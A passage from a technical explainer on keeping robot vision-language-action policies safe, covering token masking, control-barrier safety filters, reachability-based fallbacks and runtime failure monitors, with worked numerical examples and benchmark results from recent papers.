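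The logic also measures how well a motion satisfies a rule. This number is called robustness. For an "always" rule, it is the smallest margin at any moment:

$$\rho=\min_t\,(d_t-20)$$

If the distance goes from 60 to 45 to 32 mm, the robustness is 12 mm. If it ever drops to 15 mm, the robustness is −5 mm and the motion breaks the rule.

### Masking and weighting

SafeDec, the method that Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDec*, propose, applies such rules to robots that drive around indoors by choosing from a short list of actions, such as moving forward or turning. A simple motion model predicts where each action would take the robot. In hard mode, the software sets the score of every rule-breaking action to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero. In soft mode, it adds a bonus that grows with the robustness $r_i$ of action $i$:

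$$\tilde\ell_i=\ell_i+\beta\,e^{\alpha r_i}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the original score, and the engineer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Suppose the example arm's gripper is 40 mm from the box and the controller can choose from three tokens, with scores of 4, 3 and 0. For the soft mode, let $\alpha=0.1$ with $r_i$ in centimetres.

| Token | Margin | No rule | Hard | Soft, β = 5 | Soft, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
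| Bin 192 (+25.2 mm) | −5.2 mm | 72.1% | 0% | 45.4% | 8.8% |
| Bin 153 (+10.0 mm) | +10.0 mm | 26.5% | 95.3% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Bin 64 (−24.8 mm) | +44.8 mm | 1.3% | 4.7% | 18.1% | 75.9% |

Hard masking prevents the violation, and the robot usually takes the shorter forward step instead. It also makes the backward jerk 3.6 times as likely, because it redistributes bin 192's probability among the remaining tokens.

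The soft mode is harder to tune. With β = 5, the forbidden token is still the most likely, so a greedy controller would always choose it. With β = 10, the bonus for a large margin from the box outweighs the network's probabilities, and the arm usually jerks backwards, which could endanger someone standing behind the gripper.

Kapoor and colleagues tested both modes in simulated homes with three navigation models and 200 episodes per setting. They also tested a shield that replaces any rule-breaking action the model chooses with a default one, such as turning on the spot. The table gives the results for a rule to stay out of marked zones. The first number in each cell is the share of episodes in which the robot followed the rule, and the second is the success rate.

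| Method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 72% / 82.5% | 75.5% / 82% | 77% / 82.5% |
| Replacing the action afterwards | 100% / 72% | 100% / 78.5% | 100% / 75.5% |
| Hard masking | 100% / 72.5% | 100% / 81% | 100% / 78.5% |
| Soft weighting | 93% / 76% | 83% / 82.5% | 87.5% / 83.5% |

Across this and three other rules, hard masking succeeded 0.5 to 5 percentage points more often than replacement. Masking probably did better because it uses the network's next-ranked action, which usually still serves the task, while replacement uses a default action that doesn't. Compared with having no rule, masking lowered the success rate by 1 to 13.5 percentage points.

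Masking also helped a policy already trained with safety penalties. On a benchmark with fragile and dangerous objects, it cut the policy's average safety cost from 0.205 to 0.015, while the success rate fell from 86.5% to 82%.

### The smallest change that satisfies the rule

Masking has a mathematical justification. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, look for the distribution that never picks a forbidden action and otherwise stays as close as possible to the network's own, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $S$ is the set of allowed actions and $\pi$ the network's distribution, the answer is

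$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{b\in S}\pi(b)}\quad\text{for } a\in S,\qquad \pi^*(a)=0\quad\text{otherwise}$$

This is the "Hard" column of the three-token example. The divergence equals $-\ln$ of the total probability that the network assigned to the allowed actions. In the example, that probability is 27.9% and the divergence is 1.28. So even the smallest sufficient change can be large, and it grows without limit as the network's probability for a forbidden action approaches 100%.

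Yüksel and Aksaray extend SafeDec to look further ahead. SafeDec predicts only one step ahead, which is enough to enforce "never enter this zone" but not "reach the charger within 150 steps". Driving away from the charger at step 100 breaks no rule at that step, but it may make the deadline impossible to meet. Their method simulates each candidate action followed by a backup controller designed only to satisfy the rule. It allows the action if the simulated run satisfies the rule.

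One test required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others while looking for a laptop. No run satisfied this rule without the method, but all 200 did with it, for each of three navigation models and two backup controllers. The effect on the laptop search varied widely. SPOC's success rate fell from 81.5% to 71.5% with one backup controller and to 59% with the other, while FLaRe's fell from 100% to 99% and 95.5%. A more cautious backup controller accepts fewer actions, so it overrides the network more often.

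### Commands made of several tokens

These navigation robots choose a whole action at once, but the example arm needs three tokens to specify where the gripper should go, so the software can't apply a distance rule to the first token alone. With bins, it can at least work out which positions are still possible before the chunk is complete.

Even with bins, masking one token at a time can force the network into actions it would rarely choose. Suppose a forward step has a probability of 60% but is safe only with a sharp sidestep, which the network would choose 1% of the time. Staying back has a probability of 40%, and 90% of its continuations are safe. A simple mask keeps both options because each has at least one safe continuation. The robot therefore steps forward 60% of the time, and the mask then forces the unlikely sidestep.

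*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the rest of the sequence will satisfy the rule. In the example, this gives $0.6\times0.01=0.006$ for the forward step and $0.4\times0.9=0.36$ for staying back, or 2% and 98% after rescaling. A smaller model estimates this chance, and an exact check assigns zero to tokens with no valid continuation.

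The system produces high-level plans, such as opening a dishwasher before putting a plate in it, rather than motor commands. With it, one small language model solved 47 out of 100 tasks, up from 0. Estimating the same chances for 56 motion tokens every few tenths of a second would be much harder.

### What the guarantee rests on

A hard mask protects greedy and sampling controllers equally well, since neither can choose a token with zero probability. But the mask guarantees only that the predicted motion satisfies the written rule, and the real motion may still violate it.

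**The rule may be incomplete.** A distance limit for the gripper doesn't cover the robot's elbow, or a cup it is holding that sticks out 8 cm below the fingers. Protecting a person's hand requires a separate rule about hands and a robot that can detect them.

**The arm may not move as predicted.** Yüksel and Aksaray's proof requires a motion model that matches the robot exactly. Kapoor's group added random errors of 1 cm per 20 cm step and 1° per turn to the simulated motion, and the robots followed the rules slightly less often. An arm that pushes against something or carries a heavy load can deviate much more from its predicted motion.

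**The robot may be wrong about where things are.** If the box's estimated position is off by 30 mm, a mask that keeps the gripper 20 mm away from that position can still let it hit the box.

An engineer can allow for known errors by widening the margin. Suppose the estimated distance to the box is off by up to 5 mm, and the arm misses each commanded displacement by up to 2 mm. Over eight commands without a new image, the total error can reach $5+8\times2=21$ mm. To keep an actual distance of at least 20 mm, the mask must require a predicted distance of at least 41 mm by the end of the chunk. The prediction should also start from where the arm will be when the chunk begins, not where it was when the camera took the image.

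Masking can leave only a bad option. If the gripper in the three-token example were only 25 mm from the box, both forward tokens would break the rule, and masking them would raise the probability of the backward jerk to 100%. A top-p cut-off applied after the mask would therefore keep the jerk. Applying the cut-off first, with top-p at 0.95, would remove the jerk, and the mask would then remove both forward tokens. With no tokens left, the software can switch to a tested fallback, such as holding still or raising the gripper.

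### Safe steps that lead nowhere

A rule that checks only the next step can also leave the robot stuck. Suppose the network assigns the highest probability to moving straight through the box and the second highest to standing still. The mask bars the forward tokens, so a greedy controller stalls, as it can after a failed decode. The robot never gets the cup to the tray, even though every command is safe.

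*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safe dead end" for cases where an action passes the local check but the policy then has no chance of finishing the task safely. Another controller might still be able to finish it safely.

In its simplest form, their ideal remedy multiplies the probability of each action by the chance that the policy would then complete the task safely. For example, a policy might give one action a 70% probability and another 30%, but finish safely 20% of the time after the first and 90% of the time after the second. The products are 0.14 and 0.27, so the second action becomes more likely than the first.

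Nobody can calculate these chances exactly while a robot is moving. The researchers prove how many simulated continuations would be enough to pick the right action. For this small example, their formula gives about 2,400 per action for 95% confidence. Their practical method, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute. It intervenes only when the policy's choice repeats a move that has just failed or caused a collision, breaks an explicit ban, or would end the task at the wrong moment. It then ranks up to 13 actions by probability, local safety margin and a score based on recent events.

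They compared it with their own adaptation of SafeDec's soft mode on three kinds of simulated household task. For each kind, they tested one policy with ordinary training and one with safety training. The changes are relative to sampling from the policy with no safeguard, and changes in success are in percentage points.

| Task and policy | Soft mode: safety cost | Soft mode: success | VICS-G: safety cost | VICS-G: success |
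|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, ordinary | −43.8% | −11.9 | −1.9% | 0.0 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | −36.0% | −7.5 | −14.1% | +0.6 |
| Find object, ordinary | −88.3% | −10.5 | −57.5% | −2.5 |
| Find object, safety-trained | −77.2% | −3.5 | −23.7% | 0.0 |
| Fetch, ordinary | −80.3% | −18.0 | −28.4% | +2.3 |
| Fetch, safety-trained | −49.7% | −20.3 | −13.3% | −1.2 |

VICS-G reduced violations in all six settings and changed the success rate by at most 2.5 points. The smallest reduction, 1.9%, amounts to about five fewer violations in 160 episodes, which could easily be due to chance.

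The soft mode prevented far more violations. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a robot can also lower its cost by giving up early, and episodes were shorter in the soft mode, but this explains only part of the difference. In the "find object" task with the ordinary policy, episodes were 23% shorter, but the cost per step still fell by about 85%. Someone who cares more about avoiding collisions than finishing tasks could reasonably prefer the soft mode.

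It is also unclear how much of VICS-G's benefit comes from looking ahead. Removing the part of the score that stands in for future outcomes increased violations in five of six settings, but in the sixth the robot did better without it. The rest of the method mainly stops the robot from repeating failed moves. In a test with imperfect motion, a simpler rule that switches actions after a failure lowered the cost by only 1.3%, compared with 15.9% for VICS-G using feedback from the previous move.

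In the same test, the robot completed 55.7% of its tasks with VICS-G, but it completed only 28.9% without a violation, compared with 28.6% when it had no safeguard. So although VICS-G reduced the number of violations, it hardly changed how often the robot finished a task without any. VICS-G also received its collision reports from the simulator. A real arm would have to detect failed or harmful moves with its own sensors, and Nguyen's group has not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

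## Filtering commands before they reach the motors

A safety filter runs after the detokenizer, one stage later than a token mask. It takes a finished command in physical units, such as a gripper velocity, and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot within a set of safe states. Because it acts on physical commands, it works equally well with bins, FAST tokens or a flow policy. It can also slow a dangerous movement to whatever speed is still safe, whereas a mask can only choose among the tokens in the vocabulary.

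### A speed limit that depends on distance

Most filters for VLA models use a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the robot's state that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. If the example arm's gripper is 10 cm from a box and must stay at least 2 cm away, $h$ is the distance minus the margin, or 8 cm.

The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h\ge-\kappa h$$

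The rate constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining clearance. If the condition holds at every moment, $h$ never drops below $h_0e^{-\kappa t}$, where $h_0$ is its starting value. This means $h$ can approach zero but can't cross it, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. Control engineers call this forward invariance.

When the gripper approaches the box at speed $v$, $h$ falls at the same rate. With $\kappa=2$ per second, the condition allows at most $2\times0.08=0.16$ m/s. If the model commands 0.5 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.16 m/s. The limit falls as the gripper gets closer. After one second, the gripper is 3.1 cm from the box and may approach at only 2 cm/s.

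A larger rate constant makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. With $\kappa=10$, the speed limit at 10 cm would be 0.8 m/s, above the arm's top speed. The filter would not slow the arm until the gripper was 7 cm away, and the arm would then have to brake hard.

For motion in several directions, the filter solves a small optimization problem before each command:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\kappa h(x)$$

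Here $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal action, $f$ describes how the robot's state $x$ changes without a command, and $g$ describes the effect of the command. If the model commands 0.5 m/s towards the box and 0.2 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the box to 0.16 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

### The same protection at any temperature

The constraint doesn't include the nominal action, so the guarantee holds for any command the model might propose, whether it comes from greedy decoding, sampling at temperature 2 or a badly trained network. The proof doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely each command is. If the example arm draws bin 192, the filter shortens the forward step from 25.2 to 16 mm, and it would also shorten the step for the most extreme forward bin to 16 mm.

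As with a token mask, this protection is limited by the accuracy of the hazard description and the model of the robot's motion. It also works only if at least one permitted command exists, and it covers only the hazards in $h$. The backward jerk of bin 64 increases the distance to the box, so the filter allows it even if someone is standing behind the gripper. Without a second constraint to protect that person, the temperature still determines how often the arm jerks towards them.

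An approaching obstacle makes the limit stricter. If the box slides towards the gripper at 0.1 m/s, the permitted approach speed drops from 0.16 to 0.06 m/s. If a hand approaches at 1.5 m/s, the gripper would have to retreat at 1.34 m/s, but its top speed is 0.5 m/s, so no command satisfies the condition.

Most of the published tests used π0.5 or other policies that start from random noise and have no softmax temperature. The claim that filters work at any temperature is therefore based on the proof rather than on an experiment that varied the temperature.

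### AEGIS

To apply this method, a robot first has to find the obstacle. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS that does this from camera images and works with an existing model without retraining:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. A detector locates that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
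3. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around those points. A second ellipsoid of fixed size encloses the gripper.
4. The filter computes $h$ from the gap between the two ellipsoids and corrects each command, using $\kappa=10$ at 20 commands a second. This takes about 0.36 ms per command.

The researchers prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if it starts in a safe position, the system has identified the right obstacle, and each ellipsoid completely encloses its object. The second step can break the last assumption, because the points it discards may belong to a handle or a spout.

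To test AEGIS, Hu's group created SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target object and another with it in the arm's path. With 50 episodes for each of these 32 scenarios, the benchmark has 1,600 episodes. A collision doesn't end the episode, so a robot can hit an obstacle and still complete the task. The table shows the results when the model controlled both the gripper's position and its rotation.

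| Tasks | No collision: π0.5 alone | No collision: with AEGIS | Success: π0.5 alone | Success: with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

When the model controlled only the gripper's position, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9% and the success rate from 50.9% to 68.1%.

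Avoiding collisions often helped the robot finish, because a knocked-over obstacle can hide the target. On the long tasks, though, success fell by eight percentage points. Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes, although under the theorem the gripper should have none. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to errors in locating the obstacle, and some to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't protect.

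### Moving hazards and the rest of the arm

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, because a large vision-language model is too slow to run before every command. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the robot's own policy to identify obstacles. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which gives some parts of the image more weight than others. The paper reports that one head in π0.5 gives most of its weight to the object the arm is about to handle. The paper's filter, KNOWS, lets the robot approach that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly gets the most weight, KNOWS treats them all as obstacles.

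Reading the head takes 0.8 ms, and a small tracker updates the objects' positions before every command. The researchers added SafeLIBERO scenes in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds. With a filter that located the obstacle only at the start, the robot had collisions in 71% of these episodes on average, compared with 27% with KNOWS. When obstacles were stationary, the collision rate was higher with KNOWS than with the simpler filter (27% against 21%), but the simpler filter received the obstacle's identity from the simulator.

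Both systems protect only the gripper. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, uses five ellipsoids to cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. In stationary scenes, collisions occurred in 25.2% of episodes with this filter, compared with 31.3% when only the gripper was protected. The filter also follows a moving obstacle by tracking small patches of the image. Across six patterns of motion, collisions occurred in 65.6% of episodes without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the new filter. Moving the obstacle by more than 1 mm counts as a collision, so many of these were slight. The robot touched the obstacle in 13.2% of episodes with the new filter, compared with 53.9% without one.

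On a small real arm, the filter reduced the number of episodes with contact from 11 to 3 out of 16, but completed tasks also fell from 13 to 11.

A held object can also hit things. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect both the whole arm and whatever it is carrying. Instead of fitting an ellipsoid to each obstacle, they divide the workspace into small cells, mark the occupied ones and calculate $h$ for the free space by solving Poisson's equation:

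$$\nabla^2h=-c,\qquad h=0\text{ on every obstacle surface}$$

With a constant $c>0$, the solution between two walls a distance $L$ apart is $h=\tfrac{c}{2}x(L-x)$, where $x$ is the distance from one wall. This solution is zero at both walls and highest in the middle. The same equation can be solved for obstacles of any shape. The filter checks hundreds of points on the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles slightly to cover the gaps between the points. When the gripper picks up an object, the filter adds points for it.

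Wilkinson's group ran all the methods below on SafeLIBERO under the same rules. The simulator supplied the obstacle labels, so AEGIS didn't have to identify the obstacle itself.

| Method | No collision | Success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held object not protected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

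VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed about the same share of tasks safely. It mostly turned successes with a collision into failures without one. Avoiding a collision is worth failing the task if the obstacle might be a person's hand, but not if it is an empty milk carton.

### Correcting a whole chunk

A filter that corrects one command at a time ignores what the model plans to do next. If the sixth command in a chunk would hit a box, the filter may not react until the fifth, when only a sharp correction is left. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, correct all the commands in a chunk together:

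$$\min_{u,\xi}\;\sum_k\|u_k-u_k^{\text{nom}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_k\|u_k-u_{k-1}\|^2+\rho\sum_k\xi_k$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad h_{k+1}\ge(1-\gamma)h_k-\xi_k,\qquad\xi_k\ge0$$

The first term keeps the commands close to the model's plan, and the second makes the motion smooth. The constraint is the barrier condition for discrete steps. On the example arm, $\gamma=0.2$ lets the gripper use up at most a fifth of its clearance per command. From 8 cm, that is 1.6 cm in a tenth of a second, or 0.16 m/s, as before.

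The slack $\xi_k$ lets the filter violate the condition, with a penalty weighted by $\rho$. Suppose the model commands a 5 cm step when the condition allows 1.6 cm. Leaving out the smoothness term and measuring in centimetres, the best step with $\rho=4$ is 3 cm, almost twice the permitted distance. The filter obeys the limit in this case only if $\rho\ge6.8$. Commands that exceed the limit by more need a larger $\rho$, so this method gives no firm guarantee. In a demonstration on one real task, π0 knocked over a bottle without the filter and moved around it with the filter.

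LIBERO-Safety is mainly a benchmark of 75 simulated tasks, including grasping objects by a safe part, handing things to people, moving around clutter or a person's hand, and refusing dangerous instructions. Cui's group also generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for training. In tasks with unfamiliar hands and objects, π0.5 trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%. Trained on a tenth as many, it collided in 12.7%. A conventional motion planner given exact information about the scene succeeded in 87% and never collided. Safe demonstrations therefore help, but the trained model still needs a filter.

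A flow policy also allows corrections while it is generating the chunk. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) interrupt π0.5 after each of its ten steps from noise to motion. Their software predicts where the unfinished chunk would take the gripper, finds the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition throughout, and passes the corrected chunk to the next step. The network can then adapt the rest of the motion to the correction.

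The paper reports that its method avoided collisions in 82.8% of SafeLIBERO episodes and succeeded in 81.6%, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. But the new method had an advantage, because it received the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them from images. It also seems to have had more time, because its average episode on the Object tasks lasted 306 steps, while Hu's group stopped those episodes after 300.

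### Can the robot still stop?

The simple distance rule assumes that the arm can change its speed immediately. Suppose the gripper is carrying a full cup and can slow down by at most 1 m/s² without spilling. From 0.5 m/s, it needs 12.5 cm to stop. If it is moving toward the box at that speed from 10 cm away, it is still outside the 2 cm margin, but it will have to either enter the margin or spill the cup.

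Reachability analysis identifies such states in advance. If $\ell(s)$ is the clearance in state $s$, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows command $a$, then

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_aV\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

is the smallest clearance the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For the arm with the cup, $V=8-12.5=-4.5$ cm at 0.5 m/s, so it is already too late. At 0.3 m/s, the arm needs 4.5 cm to stop and $V=3.5$ cm. A filter can use $V$ as its barrier function.

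$V$ is hard to compute. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so a table with only ten values for each would need $10^{14}$ entries. Researchers therefore often train a neural network to approximate $V$, but the proof then no longer applies.

The same idea applies to switching between controllers. In the Simplex design, a complex, unverified controller runs the robot most of the time, with a simple, verified controller as a fallback. A monitor switches to the fallback before the robot reaches a state from which the fallback can't recover, so safety doesn't depend on how random the complex controller's commands are.

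For the arm with the cup, the fallback could be braking at 1 m/s². If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the arm is moving at 0.3 m/s, the arm travels 3 cm before the next check and needs another 4.5 cm to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at least 7.5 cm before the margin, or earlier if the model could speed up the arm between checks.

### Learning what a spill looks like

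Some hazards are easy to recognize in an image but hard to write as a formula. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. People labelled images as "spilled" or "not spilled", and the researchers trained a network to predict how the scene would change after each command. They then trained a second network to approximate $V$.

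They compared three controllers, with 60 trials each:

| Controller | Spilled | Didn't lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy alone | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to a learned fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Choosing the closest command rated safe | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The third method, LatentCBF, draws up to 7,600 candidate commands at random, which takes about 10 ms. It executes the one closest to the model's proposal among those that pass the safety test. If none passes, it uses the fallback policy.

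The researchers trained the learned score to change gradually, because with ordinary spill detection it changed abruptly and gave little warning. Without this step, 62% of trials ended with the bag still on the table. They also trained the second network on movements from task-oriented policies as well as the fallback. Without those examples, the filter allowed spills in 20% of trials in a separate test with a deliberately unsafe lift.

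LatentCBF has no formal guarantee, because every part of it is learned. Sixty trials without a spill are also compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

### When the assumptions fail

Perception errors cause some of the remaining collisions. In 6 of 624 episodes, Agarwal's system gave the obstacle the same plausible but wrong name and guarded a different object. When the obstacle was moved 25 mm after the filter had located it, the filter kept 82% of its reduction in collisions, but at 50 mm it kept only 28%. Even when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and motion from the simulator, collisions occurred in 18.4% of episodes in one moving-obstacle test. Agarwal left the elbow and upper arm unprotected and only estimated how the protected parts would move.

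Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a held object can also escape protection if it slips in the gripper.

The barrier condition must also hold between checks. If the filter allows a speed of $\kappa h$ and the arm keeps that speed for a time $\Delta t$, the remaining clearance is

$$h_{\text{next}}=(1-\kappa\,\Delta t)\,h$$

This stays positive only if $\kappa\,\Delta t<1$. The example arm meets this condition with $\kappa=2$ and a check every 0.1 seconds. But if the software checked only once per 0.8-second chunk, the gripper could travel 12.8 cm at 0.16 m/s and hit the box 10 cm away. With $\kappa=10$, one command that runs 50 ms too long could cause a collision. If the gripper were moving at 0.5 m/s when it was 7 cm from the box, it would travel 7.5 cm before the next check.

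The filter may also find no permitted command, for example because a hand is approaching too fast or the arm is between two obstacles. KNOWS then makes an emergency stop. Agarwal's filter logs the problem and sends the model's original command, so a bad random draw reaches the motors just when the filter has found no safe option. An operator should replace this behavior with a tested fallback, although that may not prevent a collision either.

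### Safe but stuck

Like a token mask, a filter can keep the arm safe but prevent it from finishing its task. If the model keeps commanding the gripper to move straight towards a box, the filter slows the gripper until it hovers just outside the margin. Random sampling might produce a sideways movement that the filter allows, but that movement won't necessarily take the gripper around the box.

In Agarwal's stationary tests, the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter and 21.9% with one. Wilkinson's group saw similar failures when the model repeatedly directed the robot to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

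Correcting one command can also make the rest of a chunk unsuitable. Suppose the example arm's first command should move the cup 50 mm forward, but the filter allows only 16 mm. The remaining commands were planned from a point 34 mm farther forward. If they lower the cup and open the gripper, the cup may land beside the tray. VLPSA reduces this problem by treating the chunk as a path to follow, so the arm can catch up once the path is clear.

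A new image shows the model where the arm actually is, but that position may be missing from its training data. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS push the gripper to unusual heights, where π0.5 sometimes behaved erratically and didn't recover. One remedy is to restrict the filter to slowing the robot along its planned path. This keeps the robot in familiar positions, but the robot then can't get around an obstacle that blocks the path.

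*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) changes the demonstrations instead. Operators complete the task along curved paths and paths shifted left or right, rather than repeating the same direct movement. The total number of demonstrations stays the same. On a real arm, the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 0% for the original policies to as much as 90% with the filter and the new demonstrations.

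The argument behind this compares how often the robot visits each state. Let $p_0$ describe the direct demonstrations, $p_{\text{new}}$ the varied ones and $p_{\text{filter}}$ the states the robot reaches with the filter on. If a share $\beta$ of the training data is varied, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{mix}},p_{\text{filter}})\le(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_{\text{filter}})+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{new}},p_{\text{filter}})$$

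The total variation distance (TV) is zero for identical distributions and, as the researchers define it, at most 2. If the direct demonstrations are 1.6 from the filtered states and the varied ones are 1.0 away, an even mixture is at most 1.3 away. So varied demonstrations improve coverage whenever they are closer to the filtered states than the direct ones are. Engineers can't check this in advance, because they don't yet know where the filter will push the robot. The argument also assumes that $p_{\text{filter}}$ is fixed, although a retrained policy may visit different states.

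### Harms that distance doesn't describe

Like FEARL's safety module, a distance filter can't detect whether a cup is full, so it can't determine whether the cup is safe to put next to a laptop. It also can't distinguish a firm grip from one that crushes a paper cup. Engineers can add limits on tilt or force for known cases, and can train a filter to cover others if they have enough labelled examples.

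A model can also check the instruction before the robot moves. In LIBERO-Safety, Cui and colleagues gave two models designed for robot reasoning an image and a dangerous instruction. RoboBrain2.0-7B refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36% in the same three categories. If such a check misses an instruction to put a full cup of water on an open laptop, a distance filter won't stop the robot, because it only keeps the arm clear of obstacles.

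## Monitoring a run and deciding when to stop

A runtime monitor scores a run as it unfolds and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It is meant to catch failures that an obstacle-avoidance filter would miss, such as the example arm's gripper closing on air and carrying nothing to the tray. The monitor doesn't change any command, so other software or a person must then decide whether to stop the arm, start a recovery or let the run continue.

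Researchers mostly report ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Balanced accuracy, which depends on the alarm threshold, is the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Guessing gives 50% on both measures.

### Doubt in the token probabilities

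For a token-based policy, the cheapest signal is the entropy of the next token's probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and about 5.5 nats when all 256 bins are equally likely. The network computes these probabilities even with greedy decoding, so a monitor can still use them.

But like SCALE's formula, entropy ignores how far apart the competing motions are. Entropy is 0.69 for an even split between the adjacent bins 192 and 193, but only 0.13 if the network puts 97% on a bin that drives the gripper into a box and 3% on another. A threshold between these values would raise an alarm in the harmless case and miss the collision.

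*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested four measures of this kind on LIBERO's ten long tasks. The measures had a ROC-AUC of 44% to 54% with OpenVLA and 47% to 69% with π0-FAST. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found them close to guessing with OpenVLA, at 49% to 53% balanced accuracy.

### Disagreement between draws

A monitor can also draw several chunks and check whether they agree. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, which compares successive plans. These can conflict because they come from separate draws and different images. Each time the robot replans, Sentinel draws a batch of chunks and measures how far their distribution has moved from the previous batch's over the time steps that both cover. It adds up these distances and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.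 On a real robot pushing a chair, this part of Sentinel detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a method that raises an alarm only when two signs coincide, one of which is an unfamiliar image. To detect unfamiliar images, the researchers train a small network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful runs. The small network copies poorly on images unlike those, so a large difference between the two outputs suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

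The other sign is a wide spread among chunks drawn from the same image. FIPER sorts the predicted positions into bins and computes their entropy, because variance can be high even when the draws split clearly between two routes. If half the draws go 5 cm left and half go 5 cm right, the variance is large but the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the draws spread evenly over eight bins between those points, the variance is smaller but the entropy is 2.08 nats.

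Across three simulated and two real tasks, the best version of FIPER detected 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. A stricter type of threshold reduced the false alarm rate to 16% and the detection rate to 72%.

FIPER adds up its scores over a short window so that an isolated spike doesn't trigger an alarm. This makes sense for a run that is slowly going wrong, but the monitor is unlikely to catch a single backward jerk that lasts a tenth of a second.

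Repeated draws also take time. Gu's group found that drawing ten samples instead of one on a desktop graphics card slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by 2.2. If the example arm's network normally needs 200 ms per chunk, a 2.2-fold slowdown raises this to 440 ms. That exceeds the 400 ms limit, so the arm would pause between chunks.

### Why a confident model can be wrong

When ten draws agree, the network is giving one motion most of the probability, but that motion may still be wrong for the scene. Training does not force the probabilities to spread out when the scene is new. For example, a network might put 97% of its probability on reaching for a glass cup's reflection, and nearly every draw would miss in the same way.

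In simulated tests where the robot mostly failed in this consistent way, Sentinel's disagreement score detected only 44% of failures. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that watches a video of the run and judges whether the task is progressing. Together, the two detected 93% of failures but raised the false-alarm rate by 7%. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable when a robot is stuck but too slow to stop it from hitting someone. A smaller model that Park, Li and colleagues tested in 2026 still took 2.3 seconds per check.

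Temperature also affects agreement. In the earlier three-bin example, two draws match 59% of the time at temperature 1 and 79% at temperature 0.5, although the network receives the same information about the scene. With greedy decoding, the monitor would have to draw extra samples that the robot never executes.

### Reading the network's activations

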